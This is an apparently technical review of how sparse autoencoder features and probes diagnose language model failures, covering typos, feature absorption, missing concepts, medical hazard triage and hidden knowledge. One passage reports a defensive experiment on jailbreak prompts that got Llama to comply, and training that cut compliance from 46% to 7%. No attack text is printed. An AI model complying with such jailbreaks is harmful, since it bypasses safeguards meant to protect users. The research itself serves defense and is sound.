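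Unlike "a drink to", "the keys to" can also continue naturally with what the keys open, as in "John gave the keys to the car to Mary". A model that continues with "the" has made no mistake about who received the keys, but the audit would count it as a failure. This is only a conjecture, and the 99.3% figure can't settle it because Wang and colleagues' templates introduce every object with "a", which excludes "the keys".

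One of the audit's minor findings concerns feature 10,036, whose label is about granting or offering something to others. The feature responds most to words such as "to" and "unto", and its average strength was 2.75 in successful runs and 1.19 in failed ones. The lower strength in failed runs is compatible with the model often reading "to" as part of "the keys to the car", where it has nothing to do with giving.

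Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi have released the model's predictions, so anyone can count how many of the 42 failures begin with "the". If most do, the model didn't confuse any concepts, and the remedy is to change the prompts or score only the two names against each other.

### A general sign of unusual input

The keys feature is a sign of failure for one word in one task. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that would work for any unusual input. An SAE learns to describe ordinary activations with few features, so they expected it to need more features for unusual activations, reconstruct them badly, or both.

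Suresh and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple stories that contained no typos. They corrupted words in new stories by swapping neighboring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key or changing capitals. When every word had a typo, nearly 30% more features were active at layer 6 than for clean text. They call the additional features spurious concepts, because nothing in the clean text corresponds to them. But some could be accurate responses to a misspelling, and we can't distinguish these from real confusions by the count alone.

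Larger models also did worse with typos. The researchers added them to questions from MMLU, the academic knowledge test, and measured the effect on accuracy:

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Even with typos in 75% of words, Llama's accuracy fell by only 7.4 points on a version of MMLU designed to exclude questions that models may have seen in training. Typos may therefore cause some of the loss on the original test by disrupting recall of memorized questions.

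The number of active features in Llama rose with the typo rate, but this doesn't show that the added features caused the errors. Typos could raise the count and lower the accuracy independently. A more direct test would compare right and wrong answers at the same typo rate. The count in Llama may also have risen simply because misspelled words often split into more tokens, which gives more features a chance to activate. The small model avoids this problem because it processes one character at a time, so its 30% increase is better evidence.

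To summarize both signs in one number, Suresh and colleagues defined an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $Dz$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data. $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in training. The sum gives more weight to rare features. A feature with strength 1 adds $\log 99$, or about 4.6, to the score if it was active 1% of the time in training, and nothing if it was active half the time.

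In the small model, the average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. Passages from Shakespeare averaged 600.4. The results hardly changed when the researchers retrained the SAE from three other random starting points, since the score doesn't depend on any particular feature or its label. For the same reason, the score can show that an input is unusual but not which concept went wrong.

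### Moving activations back toward normal

The energy score can help choose training data. When Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on text with typos, high-scoring examples reduced the final loss (the model's prediction error) by about 3% more than low-scoring ones. They describe the gains for Llama as fairly minimal.

They also tried to correct the activations themselves, using Spoken-SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions whose passages contain speech recognition errors. Each passage has a clean counterpart in the original SQuAD. They trained small additions to Llama's attention weights in the layers before layer 19, so that the SAE features at layer 19 for a garbled passage moved toward the average for clean ones. Training on 5,000 pairs raised the share of exactly correct answers on new garbled passages from 49.45% to 58.33%.

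After the training, accuracy on clean passages rose from 59.97% to 67.88%, almost as much as on garbled ones. The gap between the two shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6, so most of the improvement had nothing to do with transcription errors. The model may have become better at the task in general, or at giving answers in the exact form the scoring requires.

The jailbreak experiment is closer in design to the GPT-2 audit because it compares runs that went wrong with runs that didn't. Of 9,938 jailbreak prompts, 4,571 got Llama to comply and 5,367 did not, as judged by another language model. The researchers picked the 100 features that correlated most with compliance. On average, 10.2 of these were active at the last token of a successful jailbreak and 5.3 at the last token of an unsuccessful one. Choosing features by their correlation with compliance made a difference inevitable, but successful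 jailbreaks also activated more features overall.

They then trained Llama so that its features on successful jailbreaks moved toward the average for unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new prompts, compliance fell from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.09%, and refusals of harmless requests fell slightly, from 3.5% to 3.0%. This repair is lasting and works on new prompts, so it meets the requirements for the top rung of the ladder for diagnoses.

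It does much less to confirm the diagnosis that excess concepts distract the model from refusing. The training pushed the model toward its typical internal state when it is about to refuse, which should produce refusals whatever the reason for its earlier compliance. The training also adjusted the whole set of features at once, so it can't show whether the 100 that correlated with compliance mattered. Repeating the training with raw activations as the target would show whether the features contributed anything, but Suresh and colleagues report no such comparison.

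### Features against raw activations

SAE features seem to predict trouble better than raw activations for some problems but not for others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations in Gemma 2 reveal that a question is answerable. Probes on the raw residual stream did better than SAE features on the kind of question they were trained on, and the features transferred inconsistently to other kinds. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, the features did somewhat better. At a typo rate of 20%, the energy score separated corrupted stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far raw activations lie from their usual range. This comparison only covers detecting typos, though, and a model can answer correctly despite a typo.

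Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, found a much larger advantage in models that match images with text. They predicted whether one widely used model, CLIP, would misclassify an image. On three image collections, their SAE features reached AUROCs of 0.939, 0.856 and 0.814, against 0.776, 0.682 and 0.646 for the raw activations. Most of this advantage came from fine-tuning the SAE on examples of failure. Without that step, it shrank to about 0.05. When CLIP was wrong, fewer of its most active features were specific to one class of image, and more were ambiguous or related to style. In one example, the researchers set the features for "automobile" to zero, and CLIP correctly relabeled the image as a truck. They don't report how often such corrections succeed.

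### Separating features that occur together

Comparing runs is a quick way to find where failures cluster. The GPT-2 audit took about twenty minutes on a laptop, and the problem with "the keys" appeared in all five sets of prompts. A ranking by *d* is much less useful for choosing a cause. If two features are active in the same 45 prompts, the one with the steadier strength tends to rank higher, regardless of its role in the model. More prompts from the same templates wouldn't help, because they would activate the same features together.

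Prompts for which the possible causes predict different results would be more informative. If GPT-2 small fails because "the keys to" makes "the car" a likely continuation, it should also do badly on "gave the tickets to" and "gave the answers to", but do well when John finds his keys earlier in the sentence and then gives Mary a drink. If the word "keys" itself disrupts the choice of name, the model should do well on the first two prompts and badly on the third.

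## Why a silent feature does not prove a missing concept

The GPT-2 audit concerned a feature that was unusually active in failed runs. A lack of feature activity can also suggest a diagnosis, but a model can contain a concept without any feature responding to it. If a model gets a question about a London borough wrong and no feature for that borough responds, the model may still have learned about the borough.

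### London boroughs without a feature

The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The researchers trained SAEs of three sizes, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When asked, Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, yet the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

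If the dictionary has no feature for 40% of the concepts a model has, the lack of a responding feature is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that the concept is missing at 10%. If no feature responds, that chance rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or only about 22%.

Rarity probably explains many of the gaps. About 65% of the largest dictionary's 34 million features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million live features. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one mention per 12 million tokens. On this estimate, a concept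 that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. In a smaller dictionary, several broader features may represent the concept together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this competition for features as

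$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots} \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often concept $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of features it gets, $L_i$ is the reconstruction error that remains, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. Suppose one concept occurs in 10% of tokens and another in 0.01%. If one more feature for the common concept cuts its error by 0.01, it saves 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A first feature for the rare concept might cut its error by 1, but this saves only 0.0001. Training therefore refines the common concept and leaves the rare one without a feature.

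An SAE's features depend on how often concepts appear in its own training text, which may differ from the text the model learned from. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs for text-embedding models on five collections of text. Pairs of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features. An SAE trained on news articles might therefore have no feature for a programming error that the model knows well.

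### When a more specific feature takes over

Sometimes the dictionary's feature for a concept is silent even though the concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma 2 2B using a task in which the model names a word's first letter. In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6,510 responds to most words that begin with S. It does not respond to "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe for "starts with S" classifies it correctly. Instead, "short" activates feature 1,085, which responds to variants of that one word.

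Feature 1,085 also carries information about the first letter. Its direction overlaps with the probe's only about a fifth as much as feature 6,510's does, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S". When the researchers ablated it, the score for S fell by more than 6 points relative to the average of the other letters. Ablating any other feature changed this difference by less than 0.5 points. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1,085 and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared.

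Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It results from the sparsity penalty, the part of SAE training that keeps most features at zero. Shi and colleagues show how with two perpendicular directions of length one, $w_1$ for "starts with S" and $w_2$ for "short". The activation is $w_1$ on other S words and $w_1 + w_2$ on "short". For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, a dictionary can reconstruct "short" exactly as

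$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + 1 \cdot (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

Here the general feature has strength $1-\delta$, and the specific feature has strength 1 and a direction that includes some of $w_1$. At $\delta = 1$ the general feature is silent. If $p$ is the share of tokens that are other S words and $q$ the share that are "short", the average total strength, which the penalty keeps low, is

$$p + (2-\delta)\,q$$

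With $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.05$, the total falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, and the reconstruction is equally good. Some SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, also multiply each strength by the length of the feature's direction. Absorption still lowers their total, from 0.30 to 0.27.

Gemma's "starts with S" feature is silent on "short" even when the model spells the word correctly. If the model misspelled it, a researcher comparing failed and successful runs might mistakenly blame the silent feature.

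Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Average rates reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size, so a larger dictionary might include the missing boroughs but could also make general features less reliable. The rates depend on hand-set thresholds and cover only features for first letters.

Newer results on embedding models are more encouraging about dictionary size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Some general features disappeared at intermediate sizes and returned in the largest dictionaries, which is a good reason to search several sizes before calling a concept missing. These matches do not rule out absorption, because a feature can match in direction and still be silent on particular words.

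### Concepts that one feature cannot isolate

Suppose a model represents cold, mild and hot as three stretches along a line. A feature that responds beyond some threshold can pick out hot, and one pointing the other way can pick out cold. No such feature can respond to mild alone, because any threshold that includes mild also includes one of its neighbors. Two features can identify mild together if one responds to mild and hot and the other to mild and cold, since only mild activates both. Someone inspecting the features one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model had no concept of mild weather.

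Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, in the simplest kind of SAE, one feature can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can divide all of the concept's examples from all other examples.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every SAE design has a restriction of this sort, which follows from how it chooses the active features:

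| Design | Which features are active | Concepts the design suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All with a positive score | Separable by a flat boundary |
| JumpReLU | All whose score passes a learned threshold | Separable by a flat boundary |
| TopK | The *k* with the highest scores | Lying in different directions, each with the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE (their own) | Those whose reference points are closest to the activation | Separated by distance |

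The first test of this used clusters of points in two dimensions, where each cluster stood for a concept. A feature's F1 score was 1 if it responded to all of a concept's examples and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, and SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another test, with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

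These experiments support the claim that SAE designs are not interchangeable. They are weaker evidence about which concepts a design misses in a large language model, because the remaining tests used a two-layer model of an artificial grammar and an image model. The concepts were also mutually exclusive, whereas a sentence can be both in French and about dogs. SpaDE was designed for the two properties that varied across the clusters, so its success is not surprising. Even when single features have a low F1, a combination of features might still identify the concept, as with "mild".

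Language models seem to have concepts that need more than one direction. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They also review experiments on Llama 3.1 8B in which individual features covered only parts of the concept of a year, with some responding to particular decades and others to particular final digits. A search for a single "year" feature would find only these partial features.

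TopK has another problem, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. TopK sets a feature to zero if *k* other features score higher, even if the feature's own score is positive. A concept's feature can therefore be silent just because the text contains many other concepts.

### Another training run, another dictionary

Retraining an SAE on the same model and text from a different random starting point gives a partly different dictionary. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) cite an earlier finding that only 30% of features recurred between runs on Llama 3 8B. Their own results show that the features with the largest effects can be the least stable. They ranked GPT-2's features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen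 features.

Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activations, which in some models put up to 99.9% of all variation along one direction. A TopK SAE can represent that direction with many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. When they removed the direction before training and restored it afterward, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% did.

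If a concept has a feature in one SAE training run but not in another on the same model, the model can't be the reason. Reconstructing activations well also doesn't guarantee that an SAE covers every concept. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variation in its activations, but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

### Misleading labels and unsuitable prompts

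A feature may also respond without the researcher recognizing it. Someone looking for house keys in GPT-2 small would probably skip feature 17,491 because its label is about cryptography. The borough search also relied on labels. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a prompt that named the concept, took the five features that were most active on the last token, and had Sonnet label them. A feature counted only if its label singled out the concept, so one labeled "places in East London" would not have counted for any borough there.

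The opposite error is to trust a label that was never right. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with the language model BERT in which people looked for a common theme in the sentences that scored highest on a given direction. They found one for 80% of the model's own coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. A direction with no particular meaning can therefore get a convincing label, and the silence of such a feature gives no evidence about the concept in its label.

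A feature may be silent because the prompt does not call for its concept. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for positions in a list, but they do not respond on the first line. Templeton and colleagues suggest that this is because nothing indicates the text is a list until the second line. Before concluding that a concept is missing, a researcher should try prompts that clearly call for it.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

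These problems matter less for some uses of SAEs than for others. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are powerful tools for finding concepts nobody specified in advance, but less effective when the concept is already known.

They were responding to two large studies that had found disappointing results for SAE features. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In the other study, which covered 500 concepts, several simple methods detected concepts better than SAE features did. That study also scored steering from 0 to 2 for whether the response contained the concept, followed the instructions and read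 fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, a direction computed from the difference between texts with and without the concept scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165.

Peng, Movva and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information an SAE loses when it reconstructs an activation. A classifier for a known concept therefore works better on the original activation. But an SAE also provides a list of candidate concepts, which raw activations lack. Lindsey and colleagues used such a list, from a transcoder, to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line. A feature that misses some examples does less harm here, because researchers can test each candidate afterward.

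The distinction fits most of the evidence, though it may partly reflect how people choose features. Shi and colleagues cite a later study in which better feature selection brought SAE steering close to a fine-tuning method, though still below prompting. Testing candidates afterward can rule out false ones, but it can't find a concept that wasn't among them. SAEs may help suggest which concept to investigate, but claiming that a model lacks a concept requires naming the concept first, and on this argument a probe is then the better test.

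### Testing for real absence

If a probe trained directly for the concept works on new texts, the information is in the activations, and the failure needs another explanation. A failed probe is harder to interpret, so the researcher should show that the same kind of probe, trained on as many examples, can detect a similar concept that the model is known to have. The probe also has to be applied at the right token and layer. In Gemma 2 2B, information about a word's first letter has moved to the last token of the prompt by layer 18, so a probe on the word itself would miss it at that layer. A linear probe would also miss "mild" in the temperature example.

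If larger dictionaries, or dictionaries from several training runs, also have no feature for a concept, the model is more likely to lack it. This is weaker evidence than a failed probe, because all the dictionaries may miss the concept for the same reason, such as its rarity or the shape of its representation.

The model's behavior in other contexts can be more informative than a silent feature. Sonnet's list of boroughs showed that it knew their names, regardless of which features the dictionary contained. A model that lacks a concept should fail at defining it, recognizing examples of it and applying it, so reliable success at any of these tasks is evidence that the concept is not missing.

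Finally, developers can teach the model the concept and see whether the errors stop. If they do, that alone would not prove the concept was missing, since training can also help a model use a concept it already has. The evidence would be much stronger if a probe could detect the concept only after the training, and if the same amount of training without the concept did not reduce the errors.

None of the studies discussed so far applies all four tests to a single concept. Templeton and colleagues checked the model's behavior and three sizes of dictionary, and Chanin and colleagues used probes and ablation, but both showed that a concept was present despite a missing or silent feature. Zeng and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues improved models by training them on their weaknesses, without first checking whether any concept was absent. Shi and colleagues describe a study of clinical recordings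 that comes closest to testing for absence. It separates concepts that researchers can steer selectively from those that the model encodes but entangles with others, and has a further category, "not encoded", for concepts that its probes do not detect.

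## When the concept is present and the answer is still wrong

When a probe can read the needed concept from a failed run, the model may not have used the concept, or may have used it too weakly. The probe may also have computed the answer itself from other information in the activations. A study of medical messages shows how hard these explanations are to separate.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

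Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave language models 400 patient messages and encounter notes and asked whether each contained a clinical hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. Physicians had judged that 144 did. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor".

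Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and raised a false alarm on 40 of the 256 benign cases. Basu and colleagues then averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each input and trained a probe at every layer to separate hazardous cases from benign ones. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtracted the model's 45.1% detection rate from the probe's AUROC, written as 98.2%, and reported a knowledge-action gap of 53 percentage points.

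These two numbers measure different things. The 45% is sensitivity, the share of hazards detected, which depends on how readily the model calls a message hazardous. A model that called every message hazardous would have a sensitivity of 100% and an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of cases correctly, and the model's replies were correct in 281 of 400 (70%), a gap of 26 points.

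Some of that gap comes from the keyword count, because the program did not recognize phrases the models often used, like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined program, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards were probably not missed. Another 21 of the hazards concern privacy, where a sensible reply might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

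The probe's score has a problem too. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the other half are real messages from Medicaid patients. The written half contains 132 of the hazards and the real half only 12. A classifier that knew nothing except which half a case came from would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}\cdot\frac{68}{256} + \frac{12}{144}\cdot\frac{188}{256}\right) \approx 0.83$$

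The first term covers pairs of a written hazard and a real benign message, which this classifier ranks correctly. The rest gives half credit for pairs that are both written or both real, which the classifier cannot tell apart. Calling every written case hazardous would be right 80% of the time, more often than Qwen was.

Basu and colleagues report the model's detections for each half separately, but the probe's AUROC only for all 400 cases together. Still, the source of the messages can't explain the whole result. An AUROC of 0.982 means the probe misranked about 1.8% of all pairs of a hazardous and a benign case. Pairs with both cases in the written half make up 24% of the total, so even if they included every misranked pair, the AUROC within that half would still be about 0.92. For the real messages, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only about 0.70, based on just 12 hazards.

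The more serious doubt is whether the probe detects anything the model computed. At layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing, the AUROC was already 0.96. Averaged activations at that stage mostly reflect which words a text contains, and a description of an emergency uses different words from a routine request. The researchers did not include a classifier trained on word counts, which would show how much of the 0.982 requires a language model. Within the written half, Qwen flagged 47% of the hazards and 32% of the benign cases, so its replies only weakly reflected information that was plainly in the text. It is less clear whether the model had already formed a concept of "hazard" from that information.

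### Four attempts at a repair

Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. The first used another model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer called a concept bottleneck that computes 33,732 named medical concepts and passes them on. They set 20 hazard-related concepts in this layer to chosen values. For the second, they trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average strength in detected cases. The third, "activation patching", added a direction to Qwen's residual stream at layer 22, and the fourth, the "truthfulness separator vector", added one at layer 23.

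| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
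| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The researchers did not run a separate random control for patching, and they ran out of computing time before running one for the truthfulness vector at strength 10.

In the concept bottleneck, zero was the best fixed setting for the hazard concepts, even though it suppresses the concepts the model was thought to be neglecting. Suppressing random concepts corrected even more misses. The hazard concepts were about as active in missed cases as in detected ones (0.051 against 0.053 on average), so there was little activity to restore.

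The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. The researchers trained 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active at once, compared with 50 in the dictionary that Sandoval used, and 3,695 of the 16,384 were significantly associated with hazards. When so many features contribute to the activation, changing 20 may barely alter it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports the same problem. The usual sparsity penalty left about 565 features active, so the researchers switched to a TopK design with 32 active features.

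Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But no reply changed in any of the SAE conditions, while a random perturbation at layer 23 changed the outcome in 14 cases, so someone should check whether the SAE edit reached the model at all. Better dictionaries can represent medical concepts. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compared single features with experts' annotations of 167 attributes, such as pregnancy and allergy, in the entry criteria for clinical trials. SAE features matched the annotations far more often than neurons or a random dictionary did. However, this doesn't show that editing those features would change a model's answers, which is what the triage experiment tested.

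The last two interventions are really one method at neighboring layers. Neither copies an activation from another run, despite the name "activation patching". Both add a multiple of

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{detected}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{detected}} - \bar h_{\text{missed}} \rVert}$$

where the two averages are over the hazards that Qwen detected and the hazards that it missed. The direction does seem to matter. At strength 5 the truthfulness vector gained 10 cases on balance, while a random direction lost 6.

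Still, the 19 corrections at strength 10 fall short of a repair. The researchers computed the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and they don't report its effect on the 256 benign cases. A vector that simply made Qwen more alarmist would also correct many misses and lose few detections, but it would cause more false alarms. Because $v$ separates detected from missed hazards, it is only moderately aligned with the direction that separates hazards from benign cases (a cosine of 0.50). None of the four interventions strengthened the direction the probe used, which would have been the most direct test of the diagnosis.

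### Decodable but not used

In the GPT-2 audit, the "keys" feature predicted failure, but removing it did not fix any errors. Activations contain much information about the text that later layers may not use for a given task. A probe also learns from labels the model did not have, and a flexible enough probe can compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

Control tasks address this last problem. In the version John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, researchers give each word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels almost as well as the real ones, its success reflects its capacity to memorize. If it does much better on the real ones, the activations probably encode the concept. The triage probe might well pass, since vocabulary is a real property of the messages, but a control task can't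 show whether the model uses what the probe finds.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a control of this kind and also tried to repair the failures. They asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 factual questions each. When a model got the first token of the answer wrong, they tested whether a probe on the middle layers could pick the right token over wrong answers of the same kind. The probe succeeded in 27% to 31% of the failures. A control probe, trained with a random candidate marked as correct, succeeded in 10% to 15%, so the right answer was decodable in some of the failures.

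They then edited the last activation before the output, raising its component along the right answer's direction to a level typical of successful runs. This corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size corrected at most 0.6%. But the edit supplies the right answer from outside, so it could work whether or not the model had the fact.

Ruscio and Thompson compared failures with similar initial margins between the right token and its strongest rival. When they decoded the middle layers with the model's own output step, failures with a decodable answer recovered less often than the others in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. The opposite would be expected if decodable answers were nearly ready to be output. Even when the first token was repaired, only 31% to 38% of the full answers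 were correct.

Another of their experiments comes closer to showing unused knowledge. They looked for questions that a model got right in one prompt format and wrong in another, and found 18 to 45 pairs per model. About three quarters of the way through the layers, they copied the activation from the successful version into the failing one, which corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying from a successful run on a different question corrected at most 12%. The model could therefore produce the activation it needed, and only the format of the failing prompt had prevented it. This experiment resembles Sandoval's transplant for 9.8 and 9.11, but uses many more questions and a better control.

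A model can also represent the parts of a correct answer and still answer incorrectly. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) describes probes on models that process both images and text. Using activations from just before the reply, the probes identified the items in the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly.

### A threshold in the wrong place

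Sometimes the information reaches the output but is lost when the model chooses its answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered yes every time, yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument the probe had not been trained on.

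A model restricted to yes or no chooses according to the margin

$$m(x) = \text{score}(\text{yes}) - \text{score}(\text{no})$$

and says yes if $m(x)$ is above zero. Suppose the margins are 6 and 5 for two valid conclusions and 3 and 2 for two invalid ones. The model ranks them perfectly but says yes to all four. Moving the threshold from 0 to 4 would correct both errors.

The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, but it was above zero on every trial. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 types of argument and tested it on the thirtieth, rotating through all 30, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave almost the same result, mainly because it shifted the margins by about the same amount. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

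With the premises removed, the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, so many invalid conclusions must have looked implausible on their own. When a conclusion was changed only by swapping who did what to whom, the AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had evidently done some of the reasoning in those cases.

Comparing the probe with the margin separates three diagnoses:

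| Probe | Margin | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The threshold is in the wrong place |
| High | Near 0.5 | The information doesn't reach the output |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | There is no sign of the information |

On a task about following moves on a grid, the wording of an answer gave no clues. For the small model on longer paths, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin scored 0.538, both close to the third row. On shorter paths they scored 0.704 and 0.587, so the probe detected a signal that the margin mostly missed.

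A similar check on the triage cases would compare the probability of urgent advice in hazardous and benign cases, not just count the replies that contained it. If the probability were higher in the hazardous cases, lowering the threshold for giving urgent advice would catch some of the missed hazards without changing the model's concepts. This probability is harder to measure in free-text replies than in yes-or-no answers. The experiments by Villuri and colleagues also cover only synthetic tasks and models up to 8 billion parameters.

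### Facts that a model can rank but does not state

A threshold can't explain every gap. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a measure that a uniform shift in the scores leaves unchanged. For each question they collect correct and incorrect answers, score them all, and count how often a correct answer beats an incorrect one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer ranked higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

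$K$ measures external knowledge when the scores come from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge when they come from a probe on its activations. If the internal value is higher than every external value, the model has hidden knowledge. Using the same measure for both avoids the mismatch in the triage study.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, and the probe did so in all eight.

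Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

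The comparison favors the probe somewhat, because the probe was trained on labeled answers to the same four types of question and the output scores were not. In the 9% of cases, the correct answer also came from a dataset while the other answers came from the model, so it would help to know how often the probe gives the highest score to an equally unlikely wrong answer. The practical benefit so far is small. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

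*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) looked for the same phenomenon without examining the models' internals, so it could include GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, such as by asking which band played its first gig at a certain club instead of where the band played it.

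GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step thinking. The definitions create some of this difference. Encoding a fact requires success on at least one of two tasks, while knowing it requires success on all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, it would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of the facts and know $0.9^4 = 66\%$. Tasks about the same fact aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller.

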